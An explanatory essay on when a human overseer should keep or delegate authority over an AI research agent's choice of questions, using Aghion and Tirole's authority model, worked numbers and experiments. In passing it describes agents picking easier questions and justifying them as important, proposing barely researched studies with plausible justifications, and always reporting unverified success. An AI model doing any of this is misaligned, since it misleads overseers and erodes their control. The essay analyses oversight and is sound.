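# When humans should keep authority over an AI's choice of research direction

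## What counts as a research direction, and who really decides it

A research agent is an AI system that can carry a study from a question to a written result. By the end of 2026, some of these systems can also choose the question. The overseer, the person or body on whose behalf the agent does research, then has to decide which choices about the research to keep and which to leave to the agent, a decision that ordinary laboratory software never raised. She can name the problems and let the agent solve them, or let it find its own problems and check only the results. She can also do something in between, because "what to study" involves several choices, and she can keep some and leave the rest to the agent.

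The decision matters most where resources are fixed. Suppose a flood-forecasting laboratory has 100,000 hours of processor time for the year and cannot buy more, so any hour used by one study is unavailable to the others. The regional government that funds the laboratory wants earlier warnings on small rivers with few gauges. The laboratory's director is the overseer, and she has just acquired a research agent.

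### Area, question and method

Research direction means the choice of what to investigate, and it has three levels. The area is the broad field, which here is flood forecasting rather than drought or crop yields. The question is what a particular study sets out to learn. The agent might ask whether satellite readings of soil moisture improve flood warnings on rivers without gauges, or whether a larger model would gain another percentage point of accuracy on big rivers that already have decades of records. The method is how the study answers its question, including which model to train, which rivers to test it on, what to compare it with, and when to stop.

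A bad choice of area can waste the director's whole budget, a bad question may waste perhaps a few thousand hours, and a bad method often requires no more than a repeat run. But a choice at one level can affect another. If she asks about rivers without gauges and the agent, for good technical reasons, tests its models only on rivers with long records, the study answers a different question from the one she set. Similarly, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that deciding how much evidence is enough, which looks like a matter of method, involves a value judgement when an error would have serious consequences.

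They still separate questions from methods, because the reasons for human control over each differ. They argue that choosing among questions is a judgement about what people care about, which even a perfect model cannot settle. Their reason for having researchers choose their own methods is that researchers can verify only the methods they understand. An AI that explained its methods well enough would address the second concern but not the first.

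Research direction does not include the later choice of which finished results to report, though the two are easily confused. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates reporting from setting the area and formulating the question, and observes that in earlier demonstrations people kept control of both the area and the reporting. In the best-known case, the AI Scientist, users gave the system a subfield to work in, and its developers picked the most promising complete paper to submit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of review at a conference workshop with an acceptance rate of 70%. This kind of selection happens after the budget has been spent. If the flood laboratory publishes the best three of twenty studies, its record will look well directed whatever the other seventeen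 were about, so selected papers are weak evidence of how well an agent chooses research directions.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority over a decision. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule the decision, while real authority is effective control over it, whoever holds that right. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority. Similarly, top executives often approve projects proposed by their divisions with little scrutiny.

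Formal and real authority can belong to different people because of information asymmetry, which means that one party knows more than the other about what the possible projects are worth. Aghion and Tirole imagine a superior and a subordinate who face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The subordinate investigates and proposes the one he likes best. If the superior has investigated too, she picks her own favourite and may overrule him. If she has not, choosing blind is worse for her than choosing nothing, because at least one project would be very bad for her. She approves his proposal because it is on average worth having, though perhaps not the best for her. This is rubber-stamping, or approving a proposal without knowing enough to judge it, and it is her best move given what she knows. She still has the formal authority, but he now has the real authority.

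Suppose the agent in the flood laboratory sends the director forty proposals, and she has time to look properly into two. She decides on those two and the agent decides on the other thirty-eight, though she signs all forty. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and a fast research agent can create both. They also mention in passing that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it.

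The overseer's approval makes sense only while the agent's choices serve her reasonably well. Congruence, written α, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the average fraction of her best possible payoff that she gets when the agent picks its own favourite project. If the best available study would be worth 100 to the laboratory and the agent's picks are worth 60 on average, α is 0.6. A low α can result from misdirected effort, which is competent work on problems that matter less to the overseer than others the agent could have studied. For example, the agent might write flawless papers about big, well-measured rivers.

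Even an uninformed overseer can make some use of her veto. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the serious candidate projects would leave her worse off than no project at all, she can withhold approval until her subordinate produces evidence that the proposed project is not that one. She must be able to verify the evidence. For example, a director who cannot tell whether a study is the best use of 2,000 hours may still be able to confirm that it does not repeat last year's study.

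Delegation goes further than rubber-stamping because the overseer gives the agent formal authority over a choice and does not overrule it even when she knows better. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for delegating is initiative, the effort an agent puts into finding and assessing possible projects. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to search, so in their model the superior faces a trade-off between the subordinate's initiative and her own control. Whether an AI system reacts similarly to being overruled needs to be tested. An overseer can also delegate only part of her authority. Shareholders, for example, keep the vote on mergers and changes to the charter and leave most other matters to the directors. The head of the flood laboratory could likewise keep authority over the research area and give the agent a permitted set, a range of problems or actions within which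 it may choose freely. For example, the agent might be allowed to study any question about rivers with fewer than two gauges, using up to 2,000 hours per study.

People can also hand over real authority without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and make a policy recommendation. For four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants had the formal right to choose either option, but they chose the favoured one 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, so the coin flip largely determined these decisions. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both options were sound,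 so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake, and the study covered choices of method rather than of research question.

To guard against this, Heidari and Mohseni propose that a named researcher should answer for each question, endorse it for reasons she can state, and have "real authority to reject an AI's proposals". They mean "real authority" in the everyday sense of a veto she can actually use, which on Aghion and Tirole's analysis requires knowledge as well as a title. Making the director answerable for forty proposals does not give her time to investigate thirty-eight of them. Stated reasons are also an unreliable test. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points.

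### What research agents do at the end of 2026

AI agents can now carry out a computational study from start to finish. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a problem, looks for weaknesses in the best published method, tests its own ideas and writes the paper. It improved on 86 of 107 published results. Agents can also make progress without a score to guide their search. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave teams of agents the main questions of three recent conference papers, but withheld the findings and blocked web access. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 14% to 21% for rival systems. In *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the Swedish university Chalmers presents a robot scientist that identifies biological questions about baker's yeast,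 proposes experiments and evaluates the results. Heidari and Mohseni report that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with proofs that a computer can check. Agents are worse at choosing research directions than at carrying out the research. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) finds that fully autonomous agents explore a narrow range of ideas and tend to search short-sightedly, and Du and Chung saw their agents put considerable effort into directions that human researchers find uninteresting.

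People usually still set the area, and often the main question as well. Nam and colleagues have a human define the challenge and leave the rest to the system. Fujimura's agent, unusually, formulated the question itself after a person set the area in one or two sentences. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, finds that present systems mostly work in domains that humans have chosen and rarely decide which problems are important. Authority over method has shifted furthest to AI, though unevenly. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an open AI model rated the autonomy of AI in their own work on a five-level scale. Running experiments reached level four, while designing model architectures and learning algorithms reached only level two. No task reached level five, where the AI also identifies the research objectives. The scientists interviewed by the research institute Ai2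 seem to want a similar split. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), many of the 17 began with chores such as processing data and writing code, which would free time for developing new ideas, among other things. In the newest survey, *Autonomous scientific discovery* (4 December 2026), Guo, Di and colleagues expect AI to do the large-scale exploration and execution while human researchers remain central to framing the problem.

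### The overseer's questions, in order

One argument would keep the choice of question with people whatever the consequences. Heidari and Mohseni grant that an AI might know human values perfectly, but they reply that values take shape through deliberation, so even a correct choice by an AI would bypass the process that gives the choice its authority. They say a perfect forecast of an election would not replace the vote. The comparison is strongest for public priorities, such as whether the region should spend its money on floods or on drought. It is much weaker for the twentieth study of one river, and Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices, provided people keep control of the standards and the power to reject.

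For decisions smaller than those large priorities, the overseer has to weigh control against delegation, and five questions help her do so. She should ask them separately about the research area, the research question and the method, because the answers may differ, and in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What does control cost? Setting directions takes the overseer's time, and it may also cost initiative or steer the agent away from better problems than her own. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, includes the warning that an agent may follow an unproductive line for too long, especially when the research plan lacks detail. Detail is what takes time to write. If control is nearly free, she keeps it and can stop here.

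2. How far do the agent's own choices depart from her aims? This is the question of α. Du and Chung describe one way it can fall: with no objective standard of scientific value, agents may take up easier questions and justify them as important. In the flood laboratory that is the pull of the well-measured river. If the departure is small, she can delegate.

3. Can she judge proposals before the work starts? If not, her approval is a rubber stamp. She must then spend more on finding out, or look for some other form of control.

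4. Would output review do? Output review means checking finished results without controlling which problems the agent studied. It suits fields where checking is cheap. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where verifying a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Review cannot give back the hours already spent, however, and a sound paper about the wrong river will pass every check for error.

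5. What limits should she set? If she delegates some choices and keeps others, she has to settle where the permitted set ends, how much of the budget a single study may use, and when she will look again. A limit that made sense in January may be too tight or too loose by June, once the first studies have shown what the agent tends to choose.

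## A model of the trade-off between control and initiative

Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model of what a principal loses by keeping control over an agent, and when keeping control is still worthwhile. They had people in mind, such as a board and its managers or a thesis adviser and a student. Here the principal is the overseer, the director of the flood laboratory, and the agent is her research agent. Some parts of the model apply to an AI system better than others.

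### The set-up

The overseer and the agent can carry out one project or none, and they start with at least three candidates that look alike. Each project would bring the overseer some profit and the agent some private benefit. For a human agent, the private benefit might be perks, new skills, a chance to show ability or an easier job. If they do nothing, both get zero, which is better for each of them than picking a project blindly.

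The model uses these symbols:

- B is the overseer's profit from the project that suits her best, and b is the agent's private benefit from the project that suits it best.
- α is congruence. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the overseer gets αB on average.
- β measures congruence from the agent's side. If the overseer's favourite goes ahead, the agent gets βb on average.
- E is the probability that the overseer learns what every project is worth, and e is the probability that the agent does.
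- C(E) and c(e) are the costs of investigating, to the overseer and to the agent.

Each party learns everything or nothing. Each sets its own probability of learning everything by deciding how hard to look, so E and e also measure effort. The agent's effort, e, is its initiative. A little effort is easy, but each further increase is harder than the one before.

In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering. The overseer gets B from one and nothing from the other, and the agent likewise gets b from one and nothing from the other. Then α and β both equal the probability that the two parties prefer the same project. In the flood laboratory, an α of 0.8 would mean that the agent's favourite study is also the director's best study eight times out of ten, and worthless to her otherwise.

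Nobody can describe a project before investigating it, so a contract can only specify who will choose the project. In a 1994 version of the paper, Aghion and Tirole let the contract describe the projects in advance. Under weak assumptions, the best contract still gave one party the decision, possibly by lottery, provided that the agent did not respond to money. The published model keeps this assumption about the agent for simplicity, so the agent receives a fixed wage.

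Events then happen in this order:

1. The overseer gives formal authority over the choice to herself or to the agent.
2. Both parties investigate at the same time.
3. The party without authority passes on as much of what it has learned as it likes.
4. The party with authority picks a project, or none.

### When the overseer decides

If the overseer keeps formal authority, her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − C(E)

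The first term covers the case where she has learned what the projects are worth, so she picks her favourite and gets B. In the second term only the agent has learned anything, and she rubber-stamps its favourite, which gives her αB on average. If neither party has learned anything, no project goes ahead. The last term is the cost of her own investigation. The agent's expected payoff has the same form:

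E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − c(e)

Each party raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Economists call the resulting equations first-order conditions. Writing C′ and c′ for the cost of a small increase in effort, they are

(1 − αe)·B = C′(E) for the overseer

(1 − E)·b = c′(e) for the agent

An overseer who learns nothing still gets αeB on average from the agent's proposals, so learning adds only B − αeB. She therefore investigates more when B is large, when the agent's taste differs from hers, and when the agent is unlikely to have found anything. The agent benefits from what it learns only if she has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. Control reduces initiative because the more she investigates, the less reason the agent has to investigate.

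Ordinary monitoring, such as a tax office checking returns, makes people behave better, and both sides know beforehand what cheating is. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with the control in their model, and the contrast applies to research. Their model predicts less initiative from an agent when a director works out for herself which study would be best and imposes it, but it gives no reason to expect this effect when she checks whether the agent has invented data.

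### When the agent decides

Under delegation the payoffs are

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B − C(E) for the overseer

e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − c(e) for the agent

An agent that knows what the projects are worth now picks its own favourite, even if the overseer knows of one she would like better. If only the overseer knows, she suggests her favourite and the agent accepts it, because βb is better than nothing. The first-order conditions become

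(1 − e)·B = C′(E) for the overseer

(1 − βE)·b = c′(e) for the agent

The agent works harder than before, for two reasons. First, it no longer loses its favourite project when the overseer is informed, so knowledge is worth more to it. Second, the overseer investigates less, because her findings count only when the agent has none, and this raises the agent's effort further.

### A worked example

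Let B and b both equal 1, let α equal β, and let the costs of effort be E² for the overseer and 0.625e² for the agent. The marginal cost, meaning the cost per unit of a small increase in effort, is then 2E for the overseer and 1.25e for the agent. This simplifies the paper's assumption that marginal cost rises without limit as the probability approaches one, so that nobody chooses to be certain. Quadratic costs do not rule out certainty, but the efforts in this example stay well below one.

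When α = 0.8 and the overseer is in charge, the two conditions are 1 − 0.8e = 2E and 1 − E = 1.25e, which give E ≈ 0.265 and e ≈ 0.588. Her payoff is about 0.54, which is 0.265 from her own discoveries, plus 0.735 × 0.588 × 0.8 ≈ 0.346 from the agent's proposals, minus 0.070 for her effort.

Under delegation, the conditions are 1 − e = 2E and 1 − 0.8E = 1.25e, which give E ≈ 0.147 and e ≈ 0.706. She gets 0.706 × 0.8 ≈ 0.565 from the agent's choices and 0.294 × 0.147 ≈ 0.043 from her own suggestions. Subtracting 0.022 for her effort leaves a payoff of about 0.59, so she gains by giving up the decision.

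| Congruence α | Who decides | Overseer's effort E | Agent's effort e | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Overseer | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0.541 |
| 0.8 | Agent | 0.147 | 0.706 | 0.586 |
| 0.5 | Overseer | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | Agent | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.391 |
| 0.4 | Overseer | 0.405 | 0.476 | 0.354 |
| 0.4 | Agent | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.319 |

At α = 0.4, delegation raises the agent's effort by 60%, compared with 20% at α = 0.8. But each project the agent picks at α = 0.4 is worth only 0.4 to the overseer, who therefore still does worse by delegating. The two arrangements are equally good for the overseer at α = 0.5, though this threshold depends on the costs chosen here and does not apply generally.

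In this example, the overseer can lose more by wrongly delegating than by wrongly keeping control. She loses at most about 0.05 if she keeps control when delegation would be better, with the largest loss near α = 0.77. Delegating when control would be better can lose her up to 0.24, because as α approaches zero she gets about 0.25 with control and 0.01 without it. An overseer who has little idea of α therefore stands to lose less by keeping the decision.

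### If the agent works equally hard either way

Delegation pays in the example because it makes the agent work harder. Suppose instead that the agent's effort is the same whoever decides. Aghion and Tirole do not work through this case, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Subtract what the overseer gets under delegation from what she gets with control, at equal efforts, and nearly everything cancels:

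[E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B] − [e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B] = e·E·(1 − α)·B

Who holds authority matters only when both parties know what the projects are worth, which happens with probability eE. In that case the overseer would pick a project worth B to her, while the agent would pick one worth αB to her on average, which is never more than B. An overseer in control can also adjust her own effort, which can only help her. So if the agent's effort is fixed, control is never worse for her than delegation in this model.

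With e held at 0.706 and α at 0.8, delegation gives the overseer a payoff of 0.586, as before. If she takes the decision back and investigates the same amount, she gains 0.706 × 0.147 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021, which brings her payoff to 0.607. Her findings now matter more, so it is worth raising E to about 0.218, which increases her payoff to 0.612.

With the same payoffs and α = 0.8, control stops being better once it lowers the agent's effort by about 6%, from 0.706 to 0.664. At α = 0.5 effort has to fall by a third, and at α = 0.4 by more than half. So the less aligned the agent is, the more initiative control must destroy before delegating is justified. A slight loss is enough when the agent is well aligned, though the choice matters little in that case.

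An overseer might also set the agent's effort herself by buying it more processor time. Control is still better for her, because it is at least as good at every pair of effort levels and the agent's effort costs the same under both arrangements. If the director in the example bears both costs and chooses both efforts, her best payoff at α = 0.8 is about 0.34 with control and 0.31 with delegation.

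The model's case for delegating to an AI therefore depends on initiative. If an AI system searches equally hard whether or not it expects to be overruled, the overseer has no reason, within the model, to give up the final say.

### Whose initiative is at stake

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, take the view that AI systems have no significant effort costs beyond the cost of developing them. In their version of the model, the AI works on the principal's side, learns with probability E what the projects are worth at no further cost, and recommends the one she prefers. The agent who has to be motivated is a human employee, who investigates less when the AI has the final say, and they compare him to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel.

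In the flood laboratory, the need for initiative can also be a reason to keep authority with humans. Suppose the research agent's effort is fixed, but the laboratory also employs hydrologists who look for promising studies. If the director gives the AI authority over the research questions, the hydrologists may stop looking. Athey and colleagues find that a principal who needs her employee's effort has more reason to leave the decision with him, and may even prefer a less reliable AI than the best available. Their conclusion assumes that the AI shares her aims, which is a strong assumption for a system that chooses its own research questions.

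*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) takes the opposite view, that an AI's effort does vary, because computation costs money. It argues that AI agents, or the companies that provide them, may economise on effort much as people do. It cites complaints that the coding tool Claude Code had become worse at complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator traced the decline to two design changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and another that set its default effort to medium.

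In the example, the provider's design changes lowered the AI's effort without the user choosing it, and they would have lowered it just as much whoever had the final say over the work. Delegation is worthwhile only if the agent's effort depends on who decides. Training could in principle make it do so. A system rewarded only when its own proposals went ahead might learn to put less effort into proposals it expected to be rejected. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen consider it less clear how AI agents respond to incentives than how people do, and say that the response depends on training.

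### Which decisions to delegate

An overseer can delegate some decisions and keep others. Aghion and Tirole give two reasons to delegate a decision. Doing so increases the agent's initiative, and it may make the agent more willing to take the job.

Their account of willingness sets changes in effort aside. Authority over a decision is worth eE(1 − α)B to the overseer, by the subtraction above, and eE(1 − β)b to the agent, by the same reasoning. If she lets the agent have a decision it values highly, she can pay it less or take back some other decision in return. She should therefore delegate the decisions for which this ratio is highest:

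(1 − β)·b / (1 − α)·B

The efforts cancel out of the ratio, which is high for decisions that matter little to the overseer or on which she can trust the agent (α close to 1). It is also high for decisions that matter a great deal to the agent, or on which the overseer's choice would hurt it. Employees usually choose their own clothes and haircuts for this reason. The ratio also fits how companies divide authority. Head offices tend to keep control of long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, where a division manager's preferred choice could harm the rest of the firm, and to leave manufacturing and purchasing to the division. Aghion and Tirole offer these as realistic illustrations and say that conclusive evidence would require more thorough studies.

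The easier the agent is to recruit, the higher the ratio must be. If the agent needs no persuading, no ratio is high enough and the overseer keeps every decision. Today's AI systems are close to that case, though perhaps not quite in it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that Claude's compensation and consent to its role differ from a human employee's. It allows Claude to refuse, as a conscientious objector, to help with something it thinks is wrong, and Anthropic has given some models the ability to end conversations with abusive users. The company also wants to know if Claude does not want to work for it. An AI can therefore refuse a task, but this is unlike a scientist refusing to join a laboratory unless she can choose her own topics.

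Pay has no clear counterpart for an AI. In an extension of the model, the agent responds to money and earns a wage when the overseer gets her best result. The wage makes the agent work harder and the overseer investigate less, which increases the agent's real authority. Once the agent values the wage as much as its private benefit, it always proposes the overseer's favourite project. Aghion and Tirole give General Electric in the 1980s as an example. Head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but involved itself closely in the high-technology ones, where bonuses were harder to design.

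Promising an AI system money does not seem to have this effect. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on difficult academic benchmarks and found that tips and threats made no meaningful difference to overall performance. Answers to individual questions sometimes changed a lot, but in no predictable direction. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran a similar test on 60 office tasks such as scheduling and planning. When told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, the model succeeded about as often (87%) as it did with a neutral instruction (90%). Giving the harder tasks to a stronger model with more time to think, and allowing a second attempt after a failure, raised the success rate to 100% with either instruction.

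The models in these experiments were promised rewards but received none, and nobody overruled them. The tasks had known answers, and a success rate of 90% left little room to improve. The experiments are therefore evidence against using pay to motivate AI, but they provide little evidence about how hard an AI looks for research questions. Extra resources did help in Su's test, and an overseer can supply those without giving up any decision.

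A larger B has two opposing effects on the case for delegation. It means the overseer loses more by giving up control, but it also leads her to investigate more, which lowers the agent's effort. The effect of β is clearer. When β is higher, the agent expects to do better out of the overseer's choice and has less to gain from authority, so there is less reason to delegate to it. If β in the example falls to 0.2 while α stays at 0.8, delegation gives the overseer 0.64 instead of 0.59, and control still gives her 0.54. In an AI, b and β are hard to interpret, let alone measure. The nearest equivalent of b may be how strongly training has inclined the system towards one project over another.

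The importance of initiative also depends on what the overseer already knows. Suppose E comes from experience and takes her no effort. If E is at least α, then under delegation she would do better if the agent learned nothing and took her suggestion, so she may as well keep the decision. A director who has an 85% chance of knowing which study of a familiar river is best should not leave that choice to an agent with an α of 0.8. If she knows far less about satellite readings of soil moisture, the agent's initiative is worth more to her there. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect organisations to keep control of the activities they know best, and to delegate more when a change is new to everyone than when it copies what others have done.

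Authority can also be conditional. Under an arrangement called contingent delegation, the agent starts work without asking, and the overseer can stop it later, though stopping causes some loss. She stops it only when letting the project continue would cause a greater loss. The agent keeps more initiative than if it needed approval, but less than under full delegation. For the flood laboratory, the loss from stopping would include the processor hours the study had already used.

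### What the model leaves out

Several omissions bear on the result for fixed effort, because they make control look better than it may be in practice.

One is delay. In the basic model both parties investigate at once and waiting costs nothing. A research agent may draft a proposal in minutes and then sit idle for two days until the director has time to read it. Even if its effort per proposal never changes, it completes fewer studies in a year. (Aghion and Tirole treat urgent decisions in a separate extension.)

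The overseer in the model also never overrules the agent out of ignorance. Real supervisors reject proposals on a hunch or because a topic is unfamiliar, and each such rejection replaces an average payoff of αB with nothing. For the overseer, this is equivalent to a fall in the agent's effort. In the example with e fixed at 0.706 and α at 0.8, she loses the whole advantage of control if she blindly rejects about 6% of the proposals she could not assess. Delegation can therefore be better even for an AI with constant initiative, if its overseer tends to interfere without knowing enough.

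Harmful projects strengthen the case for the overseer to keep authority. The basic model assumes that the agent's favourite project is on average worth something to the overseer. Aghion and Tirole recognise that an agent with full authority might in some circumstances impose very bad decisions, and that the overseer should then keep formal authority. Delegation can even reduce initiative if everyone knows from the start about a project that the agent likes fairly well but that would harm the overseer, because an agent with authority can fall back on it without searching. If that project is worth 0.6 to the agent in the example, and α and β are 0.4, the agent's effort is 0.32 under delegation and 0.48 when the overseer decides. In the flood laboratory, the fallback might be another study of a big, well-measured river, if it used so many hours that the director would have been better off with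 no study at all. The paper's remedy is to rule out such a project beforehand or to keep a veto over it.

The agent in the model also does not invent findings. It may withhold what it has found, but if it has learned nothing it says so, because choosing a project blindly could hurt it too. An AI system may not have that reason for caution, and it can propose a study it has hardly looked into and give a plausible justification. Su's model of AI assistants includes a simple form of this problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for unverified success always reports success. An overseer gets less than αB on average whether she approves such proposals herself or has delegated the decision, but if she has delegated it, she has also given up the right to refuse a proposal when she notices that it is poorly researched.

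The model also has only one project, so it leaves out the processor hours that a poor study takes from a better one. A research agent may pass parts of its work to other agents, which the model can't represent because it has only one agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts delegation to subagents among four enduring problems in agency relationships.

Finally, delegation in the model is binding, so the overseer cannot take the decision back when she turns out to know better. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that no organisation can promise this, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The objection is at least as strong for an AI system that its overseer can stop at any moment. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who deals with many subordinates can earn a reputation for overruling them only on important matters.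 But a reputation affects initiative only if the agent knows about it, and an AI system that keeps no memory between studies would have to learn of the overseer's restraint from its instructions or training.

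## What experiments and research funding show about authority among people

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested Aghion and Tirole's model by paying students in Zurich to play it as a card game. Principals often kept authority when giving it up would have earned them more, and many agents without authority did not search at all.

### A card game with a boss and a subordinate

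In each of ten rounds, a computer paired a principal with a new agent and showed them 36 cards, each standing for a project. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite and paid her 40 points, another was the agent's favourite and paid him 40, and the remaining 33 paid nothing. The face-up card was therefore a better bet than a blind pick. A round went as follows:

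1. The principal, who started with the right to pick the card, kept it or gave it to the agent. She could not take it back during the round.
2. Both players chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of seeing what every card was worth. An effort of 5 cost about 0.06 of a point and an effort of 100 cost 25 points.
3. The player without the right recommended a card.
4. The player with the right picked one.

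Each player also earned either 35 or 20 points from the other's favourite. The principal's α is her gain over the sure 10 points divided by the largest possible gain, 30. A payment of 35 therefore makes α 25/30, or 0.83, and a payment of 20 makes it 10/30, or 0.33. The agent's β takes the same two values. With these payoffs, the model predicts that principals will always delegate when α is 0.83 and never when it is 0.33.

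| α | β | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Agent's effort, principal decides | Agent's effort, agent decides | Principal's earnings, authority kept | Principal's earnings, authority delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0% | 16.3% | 22.8 | 68.1 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% | 13.9% | 14.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 100% | 35.5% | 26.5 | 58.7 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
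| 0.83 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.7% | 17.3 | 65.1 | 18.4 | 26.6 |

The results matched much of the model. Principals who kept the right to decide always picked their own favourite if they had seen the cards, and rubber-stamped the agent's recommendation 94% of the time if they had not. Principals also delegated more often when α was high. But they delegated far less than they should have, even though those who delegated at the higher α earned 30% more when β was also high and 45% more when β was low.

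Principals who chose to delegate may have differed from the rest in other ways, so Fehr and colleagues asked every principal how much effort she expected from the agent with and without delegation. They used these estimates to calculate what the principals who kept authority could have expected to earn by delegating. Delegation would have raised their expected earnings in 68% of these cases when β was high and in 92% when β was low.

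Not knowing α can be a good reason to keep a decision, but it doesn't explain the students' choices, because they knew what each favourite would pay them. Inexperience explains only part of the result. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, delegation rose during the first half and then levelled off, averaging 56.5% over the last 25 rounds.

When both α and β were high, the predicted gain from delegating was only 3%, which a sensible player might ignore. The actual gain was ten times as large, mainly because authority changed effort more than expected. The model predicted that agents would choose an effort of 35 when the principal decided and 45 when they decided themselves, but they chose about 27 and 59.

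The agents were more divided than these averages suggest. Depending on the payoffs, agents without authority chose zero effort 28% to 50% of the time, even though a small effort cost next to nothing and might have found a card worth 40 points. Resentment does not seem to explain this, since agents' effort was much the same when a virtual coin flip, rather than the principal, decided who had authority.

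### Why principals held on

A principal who delegated became the subordinate for that round. Sometimes she found her favourite card and recommended it, but the agent picked his own. Principals overruled in this way were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had earned the same amount from the agent's favourite without seeing the cards. Since the earnings were equal, the difference seems to come from being overruled.

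Fehr and colleagues tested whether the prospect of being overruled discourages principals from delegating. In one version of the experiment, principals who delegated could neither search nor recommend a card, so they could not be overruled. Principals delegated 67% of the time in this version, compared with 41% in a similar version where agents could overrule them, even though delegating brought a larger financial gain in the second version.

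The proposed explanation for principals' reluctance to delegate is regret. A principal who delegates and then sees the cards knows she could have had her favourite by keeping the right to pick. Regret could also explain why some agents chose zero effort, because an agent who doesn't search cannot regret a wasted search. In a separate task, Fehr and colleagues offered the students gambles, and those who refused more of them were less likely to delegate as principals and more likely to choose zero effort as agents. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people also refuse gambles for reasons other than regret.

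Principals kept a third of decisions even when overruling was impossible, so regret at being overruled cannot be their only motive. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people also value authority for its own sake. Each principal first stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision. At that effort, keeping control and delegating were equally attractive to her, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds. She later put a cash value on the same two gambles without the decision right. Most principals valued the delegation gamble more highly, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge. Risk aversion could not explain the gap, because it would have affected the cash values too.

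*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports the same preference in experiments in France and Japan. The experiments separated three possible motives: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect.

### What freer funding did for scientists

The card game isolates authority well, but a student looking for a card has little in common with a scientist deciding what to study for the next ten years. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studies real research careers by comparing two funders of American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses promising people and lets them decide what to work on. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, mainly pays for projects that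 scientists have described in advance.

HHMI was also more patient than NIH. It appointed scientists for five years at a time, reviewed them leniently the first time, and reduced its support gradually if it didn't renew them. NIH grants were usually shorter, the first review was as strict as any other, and funding stopped if a grant wasn't renewed.

HHMI picks scientists who are already successful, so a simple comparison would make its funding look more effective than it is. Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, tracking their work through 2006. The comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used each scientist's record to estimate the chance of an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how much each group's output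 changed after the appointment date, which cancels out any fixed differences between the groups.

HHMI funding raised the number of papers its scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The scientists also moved into topics that were new to them. Failures, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work, rose by 35%. That is about as much as total output rose, so a typical HHMI paper was no more likely to be a failure. Azoulay and colleagues see the rise in failures as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks, since merely picking rising stars would not be expected to produce more failures. But the additional highly cited papers and the new topics are better evidence of exploration.

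The weighting can only correct for differences that appear in a scientist's record. HHMI's reviewers may have recognised promise that did not appear there, in which case some of the 96% would have happened anyway.

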